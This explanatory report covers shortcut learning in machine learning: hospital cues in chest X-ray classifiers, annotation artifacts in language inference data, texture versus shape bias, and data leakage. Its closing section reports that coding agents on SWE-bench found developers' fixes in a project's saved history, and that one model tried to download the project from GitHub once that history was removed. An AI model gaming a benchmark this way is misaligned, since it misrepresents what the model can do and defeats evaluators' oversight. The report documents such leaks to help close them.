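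A separate network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images. It could use a metal token that technicians place beside the patient, but most parts of the image were enough on their own. The hospital also accounted for more of the variation in the networks' representations of the images than pneumonia did. This is about as close as the study comes to measuring availability, and it suggests that the hospital was easier to learn than the disease. But a learner with no simplicity bias would have used the hospital too, because knowing it improved predictions even for someone who could read the lungs perfectly. In the balanced data, where the hospital no longer predicted the label, the gap vanished, even though the hospital was presumably just as easy to detect.

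Shortcuts can exist even when a model is trained and tested within one hospital. Zech and colleagues found that a network could distinguish Mount Sinai's emergency patients from its inpatients with no errors on the test set. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with inverted colors. Pneumonia was more common among the inpatients, so a model could use the department to help predict it.

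Early COVID-19 datasets had a more extreme version of the same flaw, because researchers often took images of infected and uninfected patients from different sources. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee examined the effect in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable for clinical use*, they built a model representative of those in dozens of studies, varied it to produce hundreds more, and found that performance dropped on new datasets. They concluded that most of such models' performance comes from shortcuts. Janizek told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that a system trained on data combined this way can simply learn to recognize the datasets.

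A network can keep relying on the source of an image however much data of the same kind researchers add. The source may also be simple to recognize. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023) showed that contrast and sharpness, which depend on the equipment and its settings, can act as shortcuts in COVID-19 radiographs. Both are properties of the whole image and seem simpler than the signs of infection in a lung, although this is a guess about the network, not a measurement.

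A test at another hospital can miss a shortcut because, as DeGrave and colleagues warn, the same cue may work in both places. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a tube into the chest. A network that detects the tube could do well at many hospitals but would be useless in an emergency department, where the patients who need a diagnosis don't have tubes yet.

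Performance can also drop for other reasons. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) found that a COVID-19 model's AUC fell from 0.76 on one set of patients to 0.67 on a second set from the same institution that extended almost a year later. Changes in the patients or the disease could produce such a gap even if the model used no hospital-specific cue.

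Newer medical models have the same problem. Kauffmann and colleagues built a COVID-19 classifier on PubMedCLIP, a foundation model for medical images, using 2,597 NIH images without COVID-19 and 535 images from a more varied collection. Its accuracy, averaged over infected and uninfected patients, was 88.6%. It classified every NIH image correctly, but in the other collection it diagnosed COVID-19 in 40% of the uninfected patients. This mixture of data would mislead many classifiers, so the error rate alone doesn't show a flaw in PubMedCLIP. The heat maps are better evidence of one, because they show that PubMedCLIP treated pairs of infected patients as similar because of text printed on the images. *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity*, a chest X-ray paper from 2026, still describes reliance on the wrong cues as a major concern.

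### Answering without the premise

Language researchers have found similar cues in tests of natural language inference. A model reads a sentence called the premise and decides whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, must be true (entailment), might be true (neutral) or must be false (contradiction). To build the large datasets SNLI and MultiNLI, researchers showed paid workers a premise and asked them to write one hypothesis of each kind.

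Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a classifier that never saw the premise. It labeled 67.0% of SNLI and about 53% of MultiNLI correctly, while always choosing the most common label would get about 35%. The workers who wrote the hypotheses had left clues to the labels, called annotation artifacts. They often contradicted a premise by adding "no" or "nobody", made a sentence neutral by adding a reason or purpose, and wrote entailed sentences by replacing specific words with general ones. The use of general words may have come from the instructions, whose example turned two dogs running through a field into "animals outdoors", since both of those words were signs of entailment in the data.

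These labels were correct. A sentence containing "nobody" did contradict its premise, and the only problem was that such words appeared much more often with one label than with the others.

Some independent evidence also suggests that this cue is simple. The classifier, fastText, is a shallow model that looks at single words and pairs of neighboring words, so learning the artifacts takes little capacity. It is harder to establish whether larger models rely on them. Gururangan and colleagues divided the test questions into easy ones, which fastText had answered correctly without the premise, and hard ones, which it had not. The best of three full models got 93.4% of the easy SNLI questions right and 72.7% of the hard ones. They conclude that such models rely heavily on the artifacts. But a model that relied only on fastText's clues would get nearly all the hard questions wrong, so the best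 model must have used a good deal of other information. The hard questions may also be harder for any reader, which would explain some of the gap.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested a more specific suspicion, that models assume a premise entails any sentence made from its own words. That rule correctly predicts that "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", but it fails if the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge". Their test, HANS, contains 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates, and the rule gives the wrong answer for half of them.

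Four models trained on MultiNLI did well on its test set. On HANS pairs where the rule fails, they mostly got less than 10% right, although guessing would get 50%. One of the four, BERT, was then among the best language models, but it failed on every pair that swapped subject and object. People recruited online got 76% of a HANS sample right and did about equally well whether or not the rule held. Three linguists averaged 97%.

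McCoy and colleagues also counted how often the rule works in the training data, which few studies of real data do. MultiNLI had 2,158 examples that supported the rule and 261 that contradicted it, so the rule was right 89% of the time when it applied. In 133 of the exceptions, the premise contained a negation that the hypothesis lacked, and a model could handle those with another crude rule. By the description-length calculation, predicting the remaining 128 exceptions would save only about 700 bits across the dataset's 392,702 examples, which is too little to justify learning English grammar from scratch.

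BERT is a more interesting case because it had already learned a good deal of grammar in pretraining, and it does well on tests that require identifying the subject of a verb. Using that knowledge should have taken few additional bits, but BERT apparently didn't use it. This makes HANS one of the better real-data examples of a network learning an easy rule instead of an intended one that it could also have learned, although McCoy and colleagues did not measure how easily BERT could learn either rule.

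Adding 30,000 examples built like those in HANS, about 8% of the original training set, largely corrected the failure. When the additions left out some sentence types, BERT handled some of the missing types correctly but not others. In one case, the added examples included passive premises only where the hypothesis did not follow. BERT then misjudged every passive pair whose hypothesis did follow, probably because it had learned a new shortcut. Gururangan and colleagues foresaw a similar problem with deleting easy examples, because removing every contradiction that contains "no" would make the word a sign that a sentence is not a contradiction.

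In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT with ordinary training was between 1% and 10% accurate on the three groups of HANS sentence pairs where shortcut rules fail. Of the correction methods that preserved its accuracy elsewhere, the best raised this to between 19% and 55%.

*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) measures how well much larger models perform when nouns are removed from the questions. On complete questions from MultiNLI, GPT-4o got 81.5% right and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 74.2%. Without nouns, they kept 56% and 49% of their advantage over guessing, respectively, after correcting for bias toward particular answers. GPT-4o gave its most frequent answer to 38% of complete questions but 65% of those without nouns. Without the correction, DeepSeek-V4-Pro would seem to have kept only 22% of its advantage.

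Large models may have other ways of answering these questions, so this result doesn't prove that they can still do without the content. If a premise describes someone sleeping and the hypothesis describes the same person running, the verbs alone suggest a contradiction, and a careful human could also answer without the nouns. A model may also have seen the test questions during pretraining and memorized the answers. On ANLI, the two models kept only about a quarter of their advantage without nouns. *Lost in Inference* (2024) explains that the people who wrote ANLI tried to find hypotheses that a model would misclassify, and other people then checked the labels. That process probably removed many of the cues that a model could use without understanding the whole question.

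Datasets written by language models also contain artifacts. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers given only the hypothesis, without the premise, also do well on them. A classifier trained on one model's sentences did much better on other models' sentences than on human ones, so the models' sentences may share patterns that human sentences lack.

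### How often this happens

We can't estimate how common failure is from a collection of failures. Researchers tend to examine models they already suspect, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they reasoned that scarce COVID-19 data would encourage shortcuts. Also, a heat map showing that a classifier relies on the horse in an image is a weak basis for a paper. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared a classifier that used the tag with a deep network that used the horse and rider, and that comparison is the main reason we know what the deep network used.

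Some studies do report comparisons that found no significant drop in performance. In three of five comparisons by Zech and colleagues, models performed significantly worse at unfamiliar hospitals than at familiar ones. The other two comparisons both involved Indiana, where the small number of pneumonia cases could have hidden a real drop. Five comparisons are far too few to generalize from.

Some shortcuts go unnoticed, which makes shortcuts look rarer than they are. Experts at finding shortcuts missed the blue padding in a deliberate search, and Zech and colleagues discovered the inverted colors only when they went back through the images by hand. Publication bias has the opposite effect, and these studies do not show which effect is larger.

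The closest thing to a survey of shortcut learning comes from reviews of COVID-19 models. *Challenges of AI driven diagnosis of chest X-rays transmitted through smart phones* describes one review, by Wynants and colleagues, which found that most published prediction models had a high risk of bias. Another, by Roberts and colleagues, found that models for chest images were not fit for clinical use. These reviews avoid most of the selection problem because they examined a whole literature, not only models that had visibly failed. But they counted many kinds of methodological flaws, so their findings don't give a rate of shortcut learning. COVID-19 models were also built in a hurry from scarce data, so they are probably worse than most.

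Counting the models that rely on shortcuts may also be the wrong approach. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020), every model studied relied on irrelevant features in at least some cases, so a count would give a rate of 100%. The share of a model's decisions that change when those features are removed would be more informative. Measuring that share in a random sample of models in use would give a rate that doesn't depend on which failures researchers chose to publish.

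## Tests that set texture against shape in image classifiers

Few people would defend a classifier that relies on a photographer's tag or a hospital's metal token, because neither has anything to do with what the picture shows. Texture is harder to judge because it is part of the object. Still, some researchers think a classifier may be taking a shortcut when it identifies an elephant by its skin and ignores its outline.

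### A cat with an elephant's skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether people and convolutional neural networks (CNNs) classify objects by shape or texture when the two conflict. They started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 photographs of textures, from 16 categories such as cat, elephant, bottle and truck. The animal textures were patches of skin or fur, while many of the textures for manufactured objects showed copies of the object side by side. The researchers used a style-transfer program to combine these into 1,280 images, each with the shape from one photograph and the texture from another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant.

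Ten people saw each image for less than a third of a second and then clicked one of 16 icons. The researchers had told them there was no right or wrong answer. Four networks trained on ImageNet classified the same images. All four had classified every source photograph correctly, so texture alone was enough for them to classify the texture photographs. The object photographs contained both texture and shape. When the researchers reduced these to silhouettes or edges, the networks did much worse than people, perhaps partly because such pictures were unlike those they had trained on.

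The researchers counted only answers that matched either the shape or the texture. Shape matches made up 95.9% of these answers for people and 22.1% for ResNet50. The other three networks ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%. For the cat with elephant skin, ResNet50's top answer was "Indian elephant", with a probability of 64%.

Geirhos and colleagues then tried to change this preference by changing the data. They built Stylized-ImageNet by repainting every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that surface patterns no longer predicted the class. When they further trained an ImageNet-trained ResNet50 on these pictures, its shape share rose to 81%. It was also more accurate than the ordinary network under almost every kind of image distortion they tried, except blur. The ordinary network's five best guesses included the right class for only 16.4% of the repainted pictures,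 compared with 92.9% of normal photographs.

So ResNet50 can learn to use shape when texture is useless, but this doesn't explain why it relies on texture when both work. Geirhos and colleagues suggest, in keeping with Occam's razor, that the network may be taking a shortcut: if textures are sufficient, it doesn't need to learn much else.

### Whether texture is easier to learn

Texture is plausibly the simpler solution. A network can recognize fur from a small piece of the picture, and because fur covers most of the animal, almost any piece of the animal will do. To recognize an outline, the network has to combine edges from distant parts of the picture. A rule that ignores how the parts fit together should also take fewer bits to describe, other things being equal.

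Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, measured how well a network can classify images without using an object's overall shape. They altered ResNet50 so that it scored small square patches of the image separately and averaged the scores, ignoring where the patches were. Such a network can use wheels as evidence of a bicycle, but not their position relative to the frame. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, in images 224 pixels wide, the right class was among its top five guesses 87.6% of the time. With 17-pixel patches, this fell to 80.5%. An ordinary ResNet50 reaches about 93%, so for this kind of network, information beyond the 33-pixel patches adds only about five percentage points.

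Many of the patches that mattered showed small shapes rather than textures, though. The altered network recognized flamingos by their beaks and bridegrooms by the place where the suit meets the neck. It often recognized the tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because people hold the fish up for the camera. The experiment therefore shows that local details are nearly enough to classify ImageNet images, but not that texture alone is enough.

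Some ordinary networks seem to work much like the patch-based network. When Brendel and Bethge scrambled pictures in a way that kept the textures but destroyed the layout, the accuracy of VGG-16, an older CNN, fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. Deeper networks such as ResNet50 were less like the patch-based network, because their response to one part of a picture depended more on other parts.

A cue can be sufficient without being easy to learn. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) tested ease of learning directly by training networks to name either the shape or the texture in images where the two conflicted, then comparing how much data and training each task took. The fairest comparison used Navon figures, large letters made up of small copies of another letter. The large letter counted as the shape and the small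 ones as the texture, and a perfect classifier could name either equally well. ResNet50 and AlexNet, an older network, learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones. AlexNet also needed fewer examples and less training to learn the large letter than the small ones.

By this measure, texture is no simpler than shape. But the textures were rows of small letters, which poorly represent natural textures such as fur. The researchers also used more natural images, including those of Geirhos and colleagues, but those comparisons are harder to interpret because nobody knows how well a perfect classifier could do on each task.

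### What the training pictures reward

The preference may come from the training data instead. Texture is a good guide to the class of most photographs. ImageNet includes many breeds of dog, for example, and breeds with similar shapes may differ mainly in their coats.

Standard training also makes shape a less reliable cue than it is in the original photographs. Engineers usually add variety to a dataset by training the network on random crops, which can be as small as 8% of the picture. A crop of an elephant's flank shows the skin but not the animal's outline. When Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet50 on central crops instead, its shape share on the cue-conflict images rose from 19.5% to 28.4%.

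Color distortion, blur and noise resemble the variation people encounter in ordinary vision. With random crops, adding all three raised the shape share from 19.5% to 36.1%. The share reached 48.7% when every crop had to contain at least 64% of the picture, and 62.2% with stronger distortions and longer training.

The training objective and architecture mattered less. Across five training objectives, including several that used no labels, ResNet50's shape share ranged from 14.4% to 37.0%. SimCLR, which trains on heavily distorted images, had the highest share, but ordinary training with labels reached 40.4% with the same distortions. Replacing convolution with attention made little difference.

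The networks that classified by texture also encoded shape but rarely used it. A linear classifier could use the signals in AlexNet's convolutional layers to identify the shape in a cue-conflict image 77.9% of the time and the texture 65.6% of the time. So the preference for texture arose at least partly from how the later layers used these signals.

The network with a 62.2% shape share did better on sketches than the original, but its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell from 76.6% to 71.1%, as you would expect if texture is useful in real photographs. Some of the loss may instead come from the larger crops, which give the network less variety to learn from. The loss can be avoided, because Geirhos and colleagues trained a network that was slightly more accurate than their original one (76.7% compared with 76.1%). They trained it on both ordinary and repainted pictures, then fine-tuned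 it on ordinary ones.

Shape and texture almost always agree in real images, so training on photographs hardly ever forces a network to choose between them. Waterbirds included some counterexamples to its spurious cue, but ImageNet contains few if any images of elephant skin on anything but an elephant. The cue-conflict test therefore shows which of two good predictors has more influence when they disagree, but it can't show that the network has made a mistake by the standards of its training.

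### Predictors that people cannot see

A feature may be a valid predictor even if it means nothing to people, according to Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. Ilyas and colleagues explain many adversarial examples (images altered to make a network fail) by features that really do predict the class but that tiny, often imperceptible changes can reverse. Suppose the label y is +1 or −1, and a feature f assigns a number to each image x, with an average of zero over all images. The feature is useful if

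E[y · f(x)] > 0

which means that, on average, its sign agrees with the label. It is robustly useful if this still holds after an adversary has made the most damaging small change δ to every image:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

A useful feature that fails the second condition is non-robust. Ordinary training rewards only the first condition, so it does not favor an ear over an invisible pattern that predicts the class equally well.

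To show that such patterns exist, the researchers gave each CIFAR-10 picture a new label at random. They then changed its pixels slightly until an existing network assigned it to the new class. To a person, the resulting collection looks mislabeled, because a picture labeled "cat" might still look like a dog. The researchers trained a new network on this collection and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels. It got 63.3% right, while guessing would get 10%.

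Faint traces of visible features may have helped a little, but a second version of the experiment makes it unlikely that they explain the whole result. The researchers gave all the images in a class the same wrong label, so that every dog might be labeled "cat". A network that learned visible features from these data would classify new dogs as cats. The trained network still classified 43.7% of unaltered photographs correctly, so it must have learned something from the invisible changes that also holds for real photographs.

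The explanation doesn't cover every adversarial example. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates those that use predictive features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in a particular set of trained parameters. Ilyas and colleagues also accept that such bugs exist.

A more serious limitation is that their test photographs came from the same collections as the training photographs, so a classifier that relies on shortcuts can also do well on them. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes invisible features that are connected to meaningful ones, such as small fragments of a larger pattern, from those that are artifacts of the dataset. Either kind could have produced the 63.3%.

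In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020) takes up this distinction. He compares the artifacts to lens flares, which can help with prediction although they come from the camera and not from the scene. He connects the problem to a puzzle by Nelson Goodman, in which something is "grue" if it is green before some future date or blue after it. Every emerald anyone has seen so far is both green and grue, so we can't tell from past observations which description will fit later emeralds. Similarly, we can't tell from accuracy on existing photographs which invisible features will keep working elsewhere. Buckner doesn't conclude that we should distrust all such features, because progress in a field such as protein folding may depend on real patterns that people can't perceive.

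### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to the cue-conflict test. Style transfer spreads the texture over the whole image, while the shape occupies only part of it. The transferred textures also contain colors and pieces of outlines. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to choose by shape.

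Burgert and colleagues instead took ordinary photographs from the same 16 categories and damaged one cue at a time. They disrupted the overall shape by cutting each picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces, and disrupted smaller shapes with a 6 × 6 grid. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths fine detail but keeps strong edges, and removed color by turning the pictures gray. Twenty people and twelve networks classified the results. The table shows what percentage of their original accuracy the people and some of the networks kept.

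| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Smoothed texture | No color |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ViT (vision transformer) | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| Swin (vision transformer) | 92% | 71% | 91% | 94% |
| CLIP (vision transformer trained with text) | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

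The basic ResNet50 lost a fifth of its accuracy when the texture was smoothed and almost three quarters in the 6 × 6 shuffle. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs of this kind rely mostly on local shape. This is compatible with Brendel and Bethge's finding that their patch-based network used beaks and fingers. That network would probably have done badly on the shuffled pictures too, because the pieces were about 37 pixels wide and nearly every 33-pixel patch would include a cut.

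However, the tests did not remove shape and texture equally. Burgert and colleagues found that smoothing left 52% of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape. This difference may partly explain why smoothing reduced performance less. They also acknowledge that shuffling creates artificial edges that could confuse a network.

Removing a cue shows whether a classifier can do without it, but not whether the classifier would favor it over a conflicting cue. People kept 97% of their accuracy after the 3 × 3 shuffle, but it would be odd to conclude that they pay little attention to outlines.

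These results support a weaker version of the original claim, that older CNNs depend on fine local detail much more than people do. The basic ResNet50 lost about 20% of its accuracy to smoothing, while people lost 2%. But the results don't support the idea that CNNs are inherently biased toward texture. Geirhos and colleagues had attributed the bias to ImageNet rather than to network design. The two versions of ResNet50 in the table fit that view, since they share an architecture and differ only in training.

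Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) criticize both tests in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. When they asked 88 people to identify shapes and textures, agreement about the textures in the cue-conflict images was only 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also object to reporting only the ratio between shape and texture answers, because a network that recognizes 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognizes 80% and 20%. When they stored networks' parameters with less and less numerical precision, this score shifted toward shape even though the networks were getting worse at recognizing both cues.

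Kim and colleagues' replacement test gives networks separate images of pure shapes and pure textures, and scores each cue by how high the right class ranks among all the network's answers. ResNet50's texture preference on this test is 0.49, where 0.5 means no preference, compared with 0.77 on the old test. Kim and colleagues chose the categories and images to make the two cues about equally recognizable, so a score near 0.5 is partly a result of the design. Differences between networks are more informative than any single score.

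### Transformers and models trained with text

Newer models generally depend less on texture. In Burgert and colleagues' experiment, CLIP came closest to people overall. This may be because CLIP was trained on images paired with text, and captions mostly describe what a picture shows, not its surface detail. But CLIP's training set was also much larger and more varied than ImageNet, and this comparison can't separate the two possible causes. Attention alone doesn't seem to explain the result, since the plain vision transformer did about as well as the ResNet50 trained with modern methods.

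On the new test, Kim and colleagues found a preference for shape in three versions of OpenCLIP, an open counterpart of CLIP, and in three versions of DINOv2, which learns from images without text or labels. So a model doesn't need text to develop the preference. Swin, which combines information from neighboring areas before distant ones, was also more sensitive to shape than plain vision transformers. The old cue-conflict test showed a significant preference for shape in only one of the three OpenCLIP models.

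*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) examined whether models' internal signals separate an object from its background. In several models, replacing the textures with random ones did not impair this separation, so shape was sufficient for it, although the models may still use texture for other purposes. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), by contrast, standard image models still relied mostly on texture when tested on a new set of images with conflicting shapes and textures. Models trained with language guidance relied on texture much less. Texture bias therefore still appears under some current training methods, at least when researchers measure it with conflicting cues.

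### When a cue counts as a shortcut

Burgert and colleagues also trained ResNet50 on medical images and on aerial and satellite images. On average, removing color hurt the medical classifiers more than those for other kinds of image, and smoothing the texture hurt the aerial and satellite classifiers most. Relying on these features is reasonable. Farmland has no characteristic outline, and its texture is much of what distinguishes it from a residential area. For some medical tasks, such as examining stained tissue, color is part of the evidence a doctor would use.

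Whether a cue is spurious therefore depends on the classifier's intended use, even when the classifier and its training data stay the same. A cue is valid for a use if it keeps predicting the right answer under the conditions of that use, and spurious if it doesn't. Elephant skin is a valid cue for sorting wildlife photographs but a spurious one for sorting pictures of statues and toys, where a classifier that relies on it has learned a shortcut. Similarly, the invisible patterns of Ilyas and colleagues may be valid for organizing holiday photographs but spurious in a filter for banned images, because people can alter the pixels to get past the filter.

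Under this criterion, you can't tell whether a network has learned a shortcut by examining the network alone. You also need to know its intended use, which designers often leave vague. If nobody has decided how a classifier should label a cat with elephant skin, answering "elephant" differs from what people say but isn't clearly an error. One argument for shape is that it is valid for a wider range of uses, since rain, snow and image noise disturb textures more than outlines. The network trained on Stylized-ImageNet performed better under most distortions, which supports this argument. That is a good reason to prefer shape if you don't know where a classifier will be used, but it doesn't make texture the wrong cue for ordinary photographs.

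Texture bias is therefore weak evidence that simplicity bias leads networks to shortcuts. In a strong example, a network would choose a simpler rule that fails in the intended use over a more complex one that predicts the training labels at least as well. Texture doesn't clearly fail on ordinary photographs. Random cropping also removes outlines while leaving textures intact, so even a learner with no preference for simplicity could do better by favoring texture. There is little evidence that texture is simpler for these networks, and in Hermann and Lampinen's experiments with planted cues, shape was easier than texture to read from the network.

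## Audits of competitions and benchmarks for data leakage

Leaked information is easier to identify as a shortcut than texture is, because leaked information is by definition absent in real use. It can reach a model in several ways.

An identifier may encode the answer, as patient numbers did in a 2008 competition on detecting breast cancer.

Test items may also appear in the training data. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) mentions a study that claimed to predict gene mutations in new patients but used observations of the same patients for training and testing. Researchers usually call it contamination when a language model's pretraining data includes a public benchmark.

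Training data can leak information from after the time of the prediction. In *Medical Data Mining*, Rosset, Perlich and colleagues (2009) describe a model for predicting which companies would buy certain IBM products. They wanted to add text from the companies' websites, but they had only the current versions, and companies that had already bought IBM's WebSphere often mentioned it there. A model trained on this text would treat "WebSphere" as a sign that a company was about to buy the product.

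An AI agent that can run commands may be able to reach the answer from inside the test environment. For example, a coding agent asked to fix a bug might find the developers' fix in the project's version history.

The shortcuts these leaks allow vary in complexity. A rule about patient numbers fits on one line, but a learner that memorizes test answers has to store every one of them, which makes its solution long to describe. The extra description is short only for a model that already stores the answers because they were in its pretraining data.

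### Patient numbers that predicted cancer

In the 2008 KDD Cup, a data mining competition, Siemens gave entrants data on 1,712 patients, 118 of whom had cancer. The company's software had marked 102,294 suspicious spots in their mammograms and described each one with 117 unexplained numbers. In one task, entrants ranked the spots by how likely they were to be cancerous. In the other, they listed as many patients as they could be certain were healthy, and a single patient with cancer on the list disqualified the entry.

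Perlich, Melville and colleagues (2008) explain in *Breast Cancer Identification* how they won both tasks. They plotted the data against the patient numbers, which nobody would expect to matter, and saw that the patients fell into four groups.

| Patient number | Patients | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20,000 | 254 | 36% |
| 100,000 to 500,000 | 414 | 1% |
| 4,000,000 to 4,870,000 | 21 | 86% |
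| Above 4,870,000 | 1,023 | 0% |

The pattern also held in the test data. Perlich and colleagues guessed that the organizers had combined data on patients from different institutions. The organizers later explained that they had combined data from different time periods to get more cases of cancer.

Adding the patient's group to the model helped only a little with ranking the spots, raising the score from 0.0834 to 0.0882 in the team's own tests. It helped far more with the list of healthy patients. Without the groups, a model typically put a patient with cancer among the first 200 or so. With them, the first patient with cancer appeared at around position 1,100. The team submitted a list of 1,020 patients, far more than the next best entry.

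The rule behind this success is very short, since three cutoffs on the patient number separate the groups. But the team's best models were linear, and a linear model would have made poor use of the raw number, because the cancer rate falls, rises and falls again as the number increases. The leak was highly predictive and simple to describe, but it wasn't very available to these models until people found it and entered the groups as separate inputs.

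Deleting the patient numbers wouldn't have removed the leak, because the 117 features also helped identify a patient's group. Perlich and colleagues trained a model to recognize the group from these features, using only spots that weren't cancerous. It reached an AUC of 0.865 for the group with the lowest patient numbers and 0.75 for the group with the highest. The pneumonia networks could similarly recognize a hospital from almost any part of a radiograph. Because the features helped identify the group, entrants who never looked at the patient numbers probably benefited from the leak too.

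Rosset and colleagues, who include most of the same team, point out that a patient number can sometimes be a legitimate predictor. If the groups of numbers had reflected regions with different cancer rates, a model meant for all those regions could reasonably have used them. But in this competition, a patient's group seems to have depended on whether she had cancer, which a doctor making a diagnosis doesn't yet know.

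### Leaks that models find and leaks that people find

The same team won a second medical competition in 2008, run by the data mining section of INFORMS, a professional society. Entrants had to identify hospital records of patients with pneumonia. The organizers had deleted the pneumonia codes, which left some records with no medical condition, although another field still marked them as medical. In the test data, every such record belonged to a patient with pneumonia.

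Rosset and colleagues noticed the leak and gave their model a feature for it. They estimate that the leak alone gave an AUC of 0.84, higher than the runner-up's 0.83. But their winning score of 0.88 didn't depend on that feature. A program that builds features automatically reached the same score without it, probably because it had captured the leak in some other way.

In another experiment, Rosset and colleagues gave a logistic regression the number of condition codes in each record. The AUC was 0.80 when they entered the number as a quantity and 0.88 when they treated each possible number as a separate category. With a quantity, the model could only raise or lower its estimate steadily for each additional code, so it couldn't single out the records with none. An analyst could easily choose categories for ordinary reasons and never learn why the model had improved. They consider this the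 greater danger, because it can happen in any real project where nobody is looking for a leak.

This is better evidence about learning algorithms than the KDD Cup result, because no person had to point out the cue. It is still weak evidence for simplicity bias, because the missing codes improved predictions.

Competitors who look for leaks tell us more about incentives. *Leakage in data mining* (2012) mentions controversies over leaks in two further competitions, in 2010 and 2011. In one competition on Kaggle, a website that hosts such contests, entrants predict who survived the sinking of the Titanic, although historical records contain the answer. *The Many Faces of Data Leakage*, on krbnite's personal blog, relays the story that entrants at the top of the leaderboard scored 100% by looking up the survivors.

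A leaderboard selects for whatever scores well, even if nobody cheats. Suppose a thousand teams try different features and five of them happen to use a leak. If the leak improves the score enough, those five will finish at the top and others will copy their methods. This would happen even if the learning algorithms had no preference for simple functions. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, compares benchmark scores with the rewards used in training because both stand in for something people care about, and both can become misleading when people select or optimize for them.

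### Leakage in published science

High accuracy makes a scientific paper that uses machine learning more interesting, even without a leaderboard. Kapoor and Narayanan collected 22 reviews in which researchers had looked for leakage in their own fields. Together the reviews reported leakage in 294 papers from 17 fields. The latest count is 648 papers from 30 fields, according to Princeton University's web page *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, updated in May 2024.

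These totals don't measure how common leakage is, because Kapoor and Narayanan started from reviews that had found errors. Some of the reviews examined a whole set of papers, and the error rates they found vary widely. One on law found problems in 156 of 171 papers, and one on neuroimaging in 18 of 122. The true numbers may be higher, since most reviewers read the papers but not the code. Prominent papers can go uncorrected for years. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* mentions an oncology paper published in *Nature* in 2020 that was cited over 600 times before anyone discovered its leak.

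Many of these errors have little to do with shortcuts. Researchers in several fields tested a model on its training data, which rewards memorization. The clearest parallel to a spurious cue is what Kapoor and Narayanan call an illegitimate feature. One study, for example, predicted high blood pressure partly from whether a patient took drugs for high blood pressure. That rule is very simple, but it would be useless for finding undiagnosed patients.

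Kapoor and Narayanan also re-analyzed research on predicting civil wars. Of the 124 papers their search found, 12 predicted civil war, tested their models on separate data and shared all their code and data. Four of the 12 had data leakage, and only those four claimed that complex machine-learning models clearly outperform logistic regression, a statistical method that political scientists have used for decades.

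In one of the four papers, the researchers filled in missing values using the training and test data together, so the filled-in values could carry information about the test cases. Two others incorrectly reused a dataset with filled-in values. The fourth used stand-ins for the outcome as features. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the papers. In the other, their advantage in AUC fell from 0.14 to 0.01.

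The leaks had also helped logistic regression, but less. Kapoor and Narayanan attribute the difference to the complex models' greater capacity to fit spurious patterns. Unlike the patient numbers, a leak spread over many filled-in values has no simple pattern that a person could see on a plot, so a learner limited to simple functions would have been partly protected from it.

### Coding agents that look up the fix

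SWE-bench is a benchmark built from real bug reports in open-source software projects. An agent receives a report and a copy of the project from before the fix, then edits the code. The edit counts as correct if it passes hidden tests taken from the developers' fix.

In 2025, people who examined the agents' runs noticed that the copies still contained later versions of the code, including the fix. An agent could find the fix by listing the project's history. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that the benchmark's intended successor, SWE-Bench Pro, had the same leak.

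After this leak was closed, some agents looked for answers elsewhere. Poolside, which develops coding models, describes one case in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*. After the company removed the saved history, its model tried in one run to download the whole project from GitHub, where it is published, and search the log there for the relevant change. According to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), on two of Poolside's models, all four agent benchmarks the company used leaked answers through saved history or web search. The developers removed the saved fixes, checked the runs behind their published scores and found no significant cheating.

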